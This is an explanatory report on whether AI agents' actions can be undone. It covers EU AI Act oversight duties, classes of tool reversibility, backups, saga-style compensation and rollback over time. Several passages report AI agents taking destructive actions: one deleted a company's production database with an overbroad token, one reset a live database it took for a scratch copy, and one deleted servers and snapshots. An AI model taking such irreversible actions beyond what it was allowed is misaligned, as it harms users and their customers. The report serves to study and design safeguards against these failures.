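The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements would probably apply to an agent that screens the shop's job applicants, but not to one that repairs its code.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including by overriding or stopping them. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm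 Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

The organizations that use these systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor the systems, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must report it and suspend use.

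None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and did not alter the wording of the four articles. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly after it. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

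Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as when each use started and ended and who verified the results. A company could therefore keep a lawful log that lacks the earlier data needed for repair.

The law requires a person to watch the system, so a log alone isn't enough. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight. It looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in and a route for escalating problems. It also says many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't show that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

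### Reading the log in time

The developer who lost about 48,000 project files in September had a log of every deletion. It showed him which files he had lost, but he learned of the damage too late for the log to help him save any of them.

Software can read logs faster than a person can, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organizations running agents set up alerts on their log data. At the shop, an alert could pause the agent once it had deleted more than ten orders, before it emailed any customers. If the owner doesn't open the log until the next morning, it may list every deleted order and every email recipient, but the customers will already have read the emails.

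## Which actions can be undone?

The shop's owner sees from the log that the database has lost 300 orders and that customers have read emails promising them refunds. The owner can restore the orders if a copy of the old records survives. Nobody can take back the emails, but the owner can send a correction or pay the refunds.

Exact restoration puts everything an action changed back to its earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets the first but leaves some difference, as when a shop refunds a purchase but the bank keeps its fee. An action is irreversible when neither is possible, because the earlier state no longer exists anywhere or the consequences have spread beyond anyone's control.

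### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
- The actor can already write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deleted orders could fail all three requirements. Last night's backup doesn't contain this morning's orders. The agent may have permission to delete rows but not to load a backup, in which case an administrator has to load it. A customer may also have noticed that an order was missing and bought the item elsewhere. An audit log that held the old contents would meet only the first requirement.

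These requirements don't measure how serious a mistake is. An action can be compensable and still harm people before the compensation reaches them.

### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may use them. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
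| R0, no effect | Read rows from a database | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Save a commit (a recorded version) in Git | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Close a browser tab that holds unsaved text | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Run a command that changes database records | Never act without authorization | 115 |

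Most of the tools in the registry only read data. Of the 203 that change something, the registry lists 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 (15%) as exactly restorable. These labels are drafts, and they describe tools rather than tool use, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

Creating a table does not meet R1 because deleting the table can leave something small behind. In SQLite, a widely used database program, an empty bookkeeping table can remain if the deleted table numbered its rows automatically. Most users would accept that, so the action is compensable.

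The R4 label for database changes depends on whether anyone saved the old data. The tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested saves each change immediately, so a later command to cancel it has no effect. When they recorded the old values first, they could write them back. Their scheme therefore lets a harness treat some actions as R1 if it confirms before the call that it has saved the earlier state. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, such as a message to an outsider. Any tool the scheme doesn't recognize starts at R4.

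Even whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

### Why people disagree about the ratings

Sufi checked 150 of the tools with AI assistance, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Two tools lacked enough evidence for a rating. Of the ratings for the other 148 tools, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

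The mismatches were mostly in the middle of the scale:

| Registry label | Rated in the review | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review's labels matched the registry's for 85% of the R0 and R4 tools but only 21% of the rest. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so its overall match rate is lower than the rate across the whole registry would be. If each class kept its match rate, about 74% of all 536 labels would match.

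Actions that change nothing and actions that nobody can take back seem fairly easy to recognize. It is harder to judge whether someone could exactly restore what an action changed, and this judgment is the one that would let an agent make changes without asking. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable, the review moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The ratings depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from a tool's name, such as whether outsiders might see the change and who would carry out the recovery.

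Neither set of ratings is a reliable standard for checking the other. AI helped produce both, and Sufi coauthored the scheme, so the matches aren't independent agreement. Waghmare and Sufi also found mistakes in the AI's suggestions. In one case, the AI rated a browser search tool as harmless even though the tool has an option to save results to a file.

Many tools carry hints from their developers indicating, for example, that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the results matched the registry for 363. No hint corresponds to "compensable". For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry would have changed whether the harness requires human approval. For 20 of those, the agent would have acted without the approval that the registry requires.

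### A scheme for users who change their minds

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem: a user changes the instructions while the agent is still working. How much of the work can the agent revise? They use four classes, which mostly correspond to those in the registry:

| Class | Examples | Nearest registry class |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, fetching a web page | R0 |
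| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again | R1 |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that can be canceled for a fee; sending an email and then a correction | R2 for the ticket, R4 for an email to an outsider |
| Irreversible | A settled payment, deleting unique data that has no backup | R4 |

Programmers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that leave the outside world unchanged. They have no separate class for R3, where recovery is possible but may need a person or an outside process.

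The two schemes classify email differently because they use different tests. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a further action can produce a result that the user accepts. Waghmare and Sufi also ask what outsiders now know. A correction repairs nearly everything if the shop emails the wrong delivery date, but very little if it emails one customer's address to another. The right class for an email therefore depends on its contents, which a label on the mail tool can't capture.

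Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, a reversible action can be undone with little penalty, a compensable one always carries some penalty, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions fully. The proof follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence about how real agents perform. But it does explain why a more capable model won't solve the problem, since planning can't change what has already happened. Developers can reduce the penalty only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

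They also propose a measure of how easily an agent can adapt to new instructions:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If the shop's agent has eight tools that read data or make reversible edits, one that pays and one that sends mail, the ratio is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of 50 actions should include at least ten that can't be fully undone. This holds only if the agent uses each tool about equally often. It could instead make 49 file edits and one payment, or send 50 emails. The ratio only counts the available tools, so the owner still needs the log to see which ones the agent used.

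### What different kinds of copies can restore

In the public reports of file misuse, users often couldn't recover everything because no copy existed. Several kinds of software make copies automatically, but each covers only part of what an agent can change.

Version control covers committed files, but the usual undo command doesn't always restore everything. When Waghmare and Sufi made a commit and then undid it, Git returned to its earlier state in ordinary cases. In the middle of a merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress, so they think the R1 label for commits needs a condition.

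Some coding agents also save checkpoints, which let the user return to an earlier point in the session without having made a commit. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025, users could restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation makes the agent forget its actions but does not undo them. The checkpoints covered Claude's own edits but not changes made by the user or by shell commands, so they could not have brought back the 48,000 files that an agent's script deleted a year later.

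A filesystem snapshot works at a lower level and records a whole disk or folder at one moment, usually by keeping the old data when a program writes something new. It covers changes made by any program, including shell commands and install scripts. It does not cover a database on another machine, and an agent with administrator access may be able to delete the snapshot.

Researchers can undo more when they control the agent's entire environment. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe an agent that saves its environment and working context before every action. After a mistake, it returns to an earlier point but keeps notes on what went wrong. This improved average success on their benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The shop couldn't roll back as completely, because it can't restore its customers' inboxes the way a benchmark restores its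 simulated world.

A database branch gives the agent a separate working copy that shares unchanged data with the original. The agent could try the shop's migration on a branch, and the owner could count the orders there before and after. A branch helps only if the agent uses it before changing the live records.

If the damage has already reached the live database, point-in-time recovery can restore the database to its state at a chosen moment. This requires the system to log each operation before carrying it out, a practice Vanlightly's *Remediation* calls journaling. An administrator can load an older backup, replay the logged changes and stop just before the mistake. The software company DBOS offers this for any moment within a retention period, which is 24 hours for free users, according to its *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*.

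Scheduled backups are simpler but leave gaps. In early 2026, the cloud host Railway let customers schedule backups and kept daily ones for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. With only daily backups, the shop could lose up to a day of orders even if the owner noticed the deletion immediately. If the owner noticed after ten days, every remaining daily backup would date from after the deletion, and only a weekly or monthly one could still contain the 300 orders.

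### Three losses in 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April. The company had given Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jer Crane, said at first that three months of reservations were gone.

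PocketOS had its data back within two days. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and Tom's Hardware reported that it was apparently complete. Railway, which hosted the database, attributes the recovery to the "disaster backups" it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's request had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The access token the agent used gave it the widest possible access to the account, far more than the work needed.

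PocketOS recovered its data from a copy its founder apparently didn't know about, but other customers can't count on that. In the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted tables inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of deletion. Losing the shop's 300 orders would be more like this customer's loss, since the faulty migration deletes records and leaves the volume in place.

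In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a disposable one. According to Antipov, who retells the developer's Reddit post, the developer had connected the agent directly to a personal website's database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, using a scratch database that it empties first. The agent gave the command the live database instead.

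The command reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished because the old instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. The agent noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer that it was at fault. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and copies elsewhere, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. The harm came from one setting, the address of the scratch database. A rating based on the command's name would have missed the danger, because comparing two structures sounds like a read-only operation.

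The October case probably didn't involve an AI agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The edit represented many hundreds of days of work, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown at the time but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. The story then spread in English through reports such as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

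Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 later investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its denial comes from a named executive, programme director Mia Lindqvist, while the original claim is still anonymous. She said a backup had failed. The edit was not recovered, but the raw footage survived, so the production company can edit the series again. The premiere has moved from November to 2027.

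### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A backup gives no protection against an agent that can delete it. PocketOS recovered because its agent's token could not delete the offsite copy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), Claude Code reportedly used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources, to delete the website DataTalks.Club's servers, database and database snapshots together.

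The number of copies matters less than who can delete them. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. Copies in more than one region didn't prevent the deletion, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The fund kept its data because it also had a backup with another company.

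The shop's owner could apply the rule by listing everything the agent's credentials can delete and keeping at least one backup that isn't on the list. That backup could be in a separate account with its own login, provided the agent can't read that login. A different folder or storage area under the same account usually wouldn't be enough. In the Railway thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, one user suggests storing backups in the same project as the database, but warns that deleting the project also deletes the backups.

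A delay before permanent deletion also helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse deletions made through its website, but deletions by programs took effect immediately, according to Tom's Hardware. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the delay to deletions by programs too, and it began separating backups from volumes so that deleting one would no longer delete the other.

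Even a backup that the agent can't damage may be useless. In another support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer's restored databases kept coming back empty. Railway found that someone or something had deleted the records before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was a copy of an empty database. Its staff recovered the records from traces of the deleted data. The shop's owner can catch this problem early by occasionally loading a backup into a test database and counting the orders in it.

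## Can a later action cancel an earlier one?

A good backup could restore the shop's 300 orders, but it can't refund a customer or cancel a courier. The shop has to take new actions to do that, which is called compensation. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organize compensation for tasks with many steps. Their method assumes that someone knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes.

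### Why a long task can't be one transaction

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. If the computer crashes while moving 100 euros between two accounts, the database cancels the half-finished transfer, and nobody else sees the money missing from both.

Databases often lock the records involved in a transaction until it ends, to hide half-finished work. Other transactions that touch the same data can't proceed in the meantime, as Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains. A lock of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but if an agent spent an hour on an order for a lamp, every other customer who wanted that lamp would have to wait.

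The shop also can't put the card company and the courier inside its own transaction, because few outside companies would agree to it. Both would have to lock their records until the shop finished its work, and a broken connection could leave them waiting.

### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Each step finishes and releases its locks before the next begins, so other transactions can run in between. The steps are T1 to Tn, and each has a compensation, C1 to Cn. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

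- Every step succeeds: T1, T2, …, Tn.
- The saga stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse: T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

The order is reversed because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the shop put the lamp back on sale before canceling the courier, the courier might collect a lamp that someone else had just bought.

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system continues from the last point it saved and retries the missing steps until the saga is complete. Forward recovery makes sense if the courier's website is down for ten minutes. If the courier doesn't deliver to the customer's country, retrying won't help and the shop has to run the compensations.

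A saga gives up isolation, the property that hides unfinished work from others, so each step becomes visible as soon as it ends. Another customer might see that the last lamp is sold out and buy one elsewhere before the first order fails. Compensation then puts the lamp back on sale, but it doesn't undo the other customer's purchase.

### An order that fails after four steps

Suppose the shop reserves the lamp, charges the customer 100 euros, books a courier and emails the customer that the lamp is on its way. The fifth step is to file a customs form, and the customs system rejects it because the lamp's battery isn't allowed in the customer's country. The shop now runs four compensations, starting with the last completed step:

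| Completed step | Compensation | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4: email the customer | C4: email a correction | The customer has the right information | The customer has read the first message and may have acted on it |
| T3: book the courier | C3: cancel the booking | The courier doesn't come | A 5-euro cancellation fee |
| T2: charge 100 euros | C2: refund 100 euros | The customer's money | A delay of perhaps several days, and two entries on the card statement |
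| T1: reserve the lamp | C1: release it | The lamp is on sale again | Any sale the shop lost in the meantime |

All four compensations worked, and the saga's guarantee held. But the shop has still lost 5 euros, and the customer has been without 100 euros for days. If the customer threw out an old lamp after reading the first email, the correction came too late to prevent that.

Reordering the steps would have avoided most of this. The customs check costs nothing and affects nobody, so it should come first, when a rejection would leave nothing to compensate. The email should come last, so that no later step can fail and make it false. Designers generally put the irreversible step at the end for this reason. If other steps must follow it, they choose ones that can safely be retried until they succeed.

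This doesn't work as well when a task has two irreversible steps, since one of them has to go first. If the shop also had to buy a nonrefundable export permit, it would have to risk either wasting the price of the permit or sending an email that turns out to be false.

### Compensations can fail too

Suppose the shop requests the 100-euro refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The shop doesn't know whether the refund went through. If it tries again, the customer may receive 200 euros, and if it doesn't, the customer may receive nothing.

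Compensations therefore need to be safe to repeat. The usual method is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the shop sends the request. A payment service that has already processed a request with that label returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, to test what happens when a change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Two small open models completed 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. They recovered from the lost confirmation in only 47% of the trials they could complete normally. Plain retrying caused a duplicate effect in 53% of all trials.

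Adding keys to the requests reduced duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 simulated services checked them. With plain retrying, even the newer commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only about 21% of the trials they could normally complete. When the researchers made all 12 services check the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. So the protection depends mostly on the service that receives the request, and the shop can't add key checking to its courier's system.

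Sah and colleagues tested faults during ordinary steps, not during compensation, but the confirmation of a refund request can get lost just as a payment's can.

Asking the service what happened doesn't always help. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a service can truthfully report no refund while the first request is still on its way. A key can also expire, and a retry after that may pay twice.

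An agent may also lack permission to reverse its own action. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, requires separate authorization for every compensation. This is sensible because a refund moves money too, but an agent with permission to charge a card may not have permission to refund it. The permission may also expire during a long task. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that tested rollback of an agent's outside effects after its authority had lapsed.

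If a compensation keeps failing, somebody has to step in. The saga's guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds.

### Three systems that compensate for agents

Several research groups have adapted these ideas to language models. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans a task and then carries it out as a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds logging and recovery to existing agents. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repairs failures in cloud services and uses a separate agent to undo its own repairs.

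| System | Who writes the compensation | When it becomes fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | Before the first real action | Four scheduling problems |
| RAC | The agent's developer or the tool's maker; if neither has, a language model | Before the run, or as late as the rollback | Simulated customer service and planning tasks |
| STRATUS | Its developers, as general rules for restoring saved states | Before the run | 31 simulated cloud failures |

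**SagaLLM** stays closest to the original saga. In its travel example, a model proposes itineraries for a trip to Berlin and Cologne until the user accepts one. The system then lists five bookings and a cancellation for each. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, and the user must approve a revised plan before booking starts again. The paper doesn't specify who writes the cancellations, but Perera and colleagues report that SagaLLM relies on a model to find them.

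Chang and Geng hardly tested compensation. They compared SagaLLM with four language models on problems such as getting friends to a wedding by 3 p.m., where "compensation" meant changing a timetable, with no bookings to cancel or fees to pay. They compare individual schedules and don't report how often compensation succeeded.

At 1 p.m. in the wedding problem, an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what it has done can't compensate for it correctly, which is another reason to keep the record outside the model. SagaLLM and OpenAI's o1 each produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time, although Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly.

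**RAC** records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary and then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log backward and compensates for every completed call. It also tells the agent what it has undone.

RAC looks for each compensation first in the developer's settings, then in the tool's own description, where the tool's maker can note that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". If it finds no compensation in either place, it asks a language model. The main tests used this last option, so they are relevant to improvised compensation.

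Perera and colleagues added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

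RAC did best overall, but retrying is enough for the first task, and RAC recorded no compensations in the second. Only the flight task clearly required RAC to reverse completed actions. When the researchers repeated that task with the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs, which they suspect was due to hallucinations. Three runs per model are too few for a reliable success rate, but RAC succeeded in only two of six runs across both models, a weak result for the task that most resembles the shop's order.

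The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution, because its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In one extra run without limits, their repaired version kept replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. At the courier's fee of 5 euros each, these would have cost about 170,000 euros.

STRATUS works on systems that are much easier to restore. Before it changes a cloud service, it saves the state of the parts it is about to change. It then runs at most 20 commands and compares the service's condition before and after, using a score based on alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the score is worse, an undo agent restores the saved states in reverse order. This agent, which Chen and colleagues describe as "arguably not intelligent", makes no decisions.

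The undo made a large difference on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version of STRATUS, using GPT-4o | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 of 13 |

Failed repairs apparently left the service harder to fix, so extra attempts helped only when each started fresh. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench. But in eight ITBench problems, it took advantage of simulated faults disappearing after a restart, which real faults often don't do.

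This is closer to exact restoration than to compensation, but outsiders can still see the effects of an action before it is undone. In one of the paper's examples, a failed repair shuts a service down and raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never see the 30, but the service's customers would probably notice the outage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves outside systems.

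### Steps that have no compensation

The systems also differ in how they handle an action that nothing can offset. If RAC can't find a compensation, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because an error for every missing compensation would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text to the screen. But the shop's mail tool has no "unsend" either, so RAC might skip the email, refund the customer and report a complete rollback even though the customer still expects a lamp.

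STRATUS instead blocks any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to backup storage. This is safer, but a shop that applied the rule strictly could never email a customer, because a sent email can't be undone.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise. Like Waghmare and Sufi's rule for irreversible tools, it requires explicit authorization for actions that no later action can compensate for. The shop could then send its email, but whoever writes the rules would have another decision to make.

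Tests of POLAR, a program that checks whether an action can be undone before letting an agent take it, show a drawback of being strict. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had people list in advance which tools reverse which others. POLAR uses this list to build a recovery sequence and gives it the score of its weakest step. A cancellation fee lowers the score, and an effect on outsiders reduces it to zero. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

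Kang and colleagues tried it with six models in three simulated customer service settings. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Weaker models handling airline bookings mostly improved, while stronger models often did worse. In the retail setting, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the blocked actions may have been mistakes, but finishing about half as much work would still be a noticeable loss for a shop.

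### When the agent improvises

The designer of a saga can plan each compensation before the first step runs. An agent usually decides on its next step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody has a full list of steps to plan for. Sah and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their benchmark, and left sagas out of the comparison because no one had registered the reverse actions in advance.

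A log solves part of the problem because it records the steps the agent actually took, so a program can go through them backward even if they were unplanned. But a log can't ensure that the irreversible step comes last. An agent that doesn't yet know about the customs form may email the customer as soon as it has booked the courier.

Finding the right compensating action is easy when each tool does one thing. A developer can pair "book courier" with "cancel courier" once for all future runs. A tool that runs any database command has no fixed compensating action, because how to reverse a command depends on what it changed and what was there before.

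A model can improvise a compensation in that case, but the compensation may be wrong. Suppose the shop's agent tries to restore the 300 deleted orders by entering them again from a list. The shop's software might treat them as new orders, charge 300 customers a second time and send 300 confirmations. This would do more harm than the deletion, and the shop would need a second compensation to correct the first. The agent may also repeat its original mistake. If it still treats two equal payments on one day as duplicates, it will have no reason to restore the orders.

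How often models choose a wrong compensation is largely unknown, and none of the three systems' papers reports a rate. Perera and colleagues tried hand-written compensation pairs on seven of their tasks, but the standard version already solved most of those every time, which left little room for improvement. They report no such test for the three flights, where it would have been most useful.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that models need help with recovery. In simulated tasks where some steps had unclear results, two language models had to choose whether to wait, check, retry, compensate or hand the task to a person. When given only the evidence, they reached a confirmed safe completion in 9 of 58 cases. When a conventional planning program also recommended the next action, they did so in 30 of 58. The same safety check screened the models' choices in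 both conditions, so the conditions differed in how much the models finished rather than in how much harm they did.

However, the planner had a complete list of the ways each action could turn out, and the shop has no such list for its courier or its card company. The shop can partly make up for this by giving the agent fewer and simpler tools. If the agent books couriers through a tool with a matching cancellation, a program can look up how to reverse each booking, even if the agent improvises the order of its steps. If the agent books them by clicking through the courier's website, the log will contain a series of clicks, and someone will have to work out what the clicks did before canceling anything.

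## Why does rollback become harder with time?

A backup can contain all 300 deleted orders and still be hard to use, because the shop keeps trading after the deletion. Divergence is the difference between the saved state and the present world, which grows as others act on the changed state. Restoring the saved state may destroy work that people have done since. It may also leave in place decisions based on a state that no longer exists, for example if the owner bought less stock because the damaged database showed weak sales.

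### The migration after ten minutes, a day and a month

Suppose the shop takes 20 orders an hour, and the owner can return the database to its state just before the faulty migration.

After ten minutes, about three new orders have come in. The owner can pause the shop, copy those orders somewhere safe, restore the database and re-enter the orders. Customers probably haven't noticed anything.

After a day, the same restoration would delete about 480 new orders to recover 300 old ones. The owner would do better to load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the missing orders. But by then, one customer has noticed that her lamp order was missing and bought the lamp again, and another has complained and received a refund. If the owner restores both orders, the first customer gets two lamps and the second gets his order for free.

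After a month, the daily backups have probably expired, though a monthly one may survive. By then the shop has closed the month's accounts, reordered stock using the wrong sales figures and settled complaints with the card company. All of this may be harder to repair than the database. Someone has to go through the 300 orders one at a time and correct the accounts with new entries.

### A simple model

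Suppose that changes which conflict with the restoration arrive at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that none has occurred after *t* hours is

P(no conflict) = exp(−*rt*)

To see why, we can divide the *t* hours into *n* short intervals. The probability of no conflict is about 1 − *rt*/*n* in each interval, and about (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ over all *n* intervals, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the intervals get shorter.

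The rate depends on how much the owner restores. If the owner copies back only the 300 orders, a conflict might occur every two hours (*r* = 0.5). If the owner restores the whole database, every new order is a conflict (*r* = 20):

| Time since the migration | No conflict, 300 orders only | Average number of conflicts, 300 orders only | No conflict, whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 0.08 | 4% |
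| 1 hour | 61% | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| 8 hours | 2% | 4 | Almost zero |
| 1 day | 0.0006% | 12 | Almost zero |

The model assumes that conflicts arrive independently and at a constant rate, and neither is quite true. The rate falls at night, when fewer people shop. Conflicts may also come in bursts, which would make a clean restoration somewhat more likely than the formula suggests for the same average number of conflicts. Over 30 days the model predicts 360 conflicts among 300 orders, which is too many, since most customers who react will do so in the first few days. The model also leaves out people who only read the data, such as an accountant who uses the wrong sales figure, because they create no conflict in the database.

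In this model, if the owner notices the problem after one hour instead of eight, the chance of a clean restoration rises from 2% to 61%. For a 90% chance, the owner has about 13 minutes to notice the problem, find its cause and load the backup. The owner can extend this limit by restoring less or by blocking changes to the affected records as soon as something looks wrong, but not by making better backups.

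The chance of a clean, automatic undo falls much faster than the chance of a useful repair. Even after a day, most of the data may be recoverable. With an average of 12 conflicts, someone has to make about 12 decisions, which is annoying but possible.

Files on one person's computer usually diverge more slowly, because few other people change them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent OpenDev rarely need to undo anything older than about the last dozen operations. The paper gives no count to support this, and OpenDev's undo log covers only file changes made through the agent's own tools.

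### Restoring the original can erase later work

In their November 2026 study of reversibility classes, Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens to edits that someone makes after the agent. They changed a text file, in some cases let a second writer change it again, and then tried to remove the first change in three ways:

- A **snapshot** puts the old file back, whatever has happened since.
- A **guard** puts the old file back only if nobody has touched it since the agent's edit.
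- A **three-way merge** compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to take out only what the agent changed.

They repeated each case with four versions of the file, which all gave the same result:

| Later edit | Snapshot | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
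| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

Git and SQLite behaved much the same way. In Git, when a colleague had committed after the agent, a command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row, so dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row.

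After that deletion, the database matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compares the result with the original state would count the data loss as a success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test must check separately whether later legitimate work survived.

Reversing a change to a single record worked better. The reverse command applied only if the record still held the agent's value, so it worked when someone had since changed a different record and did nothing when someone had changed the same one.

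The researchers chose these small cases to expose particular problems, so the cases don't show how often rollback erases later work. Only one writer at a time changed the data in these cases, but in a live shop, an order could arrive between the check and the restoration. A merge also compares text or records without regard to their meaning. The customer who bought her lamp again has two orders in different rows, so a merge would restore the old one even though she wants only one lamp.

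### Rewind, repair, replay

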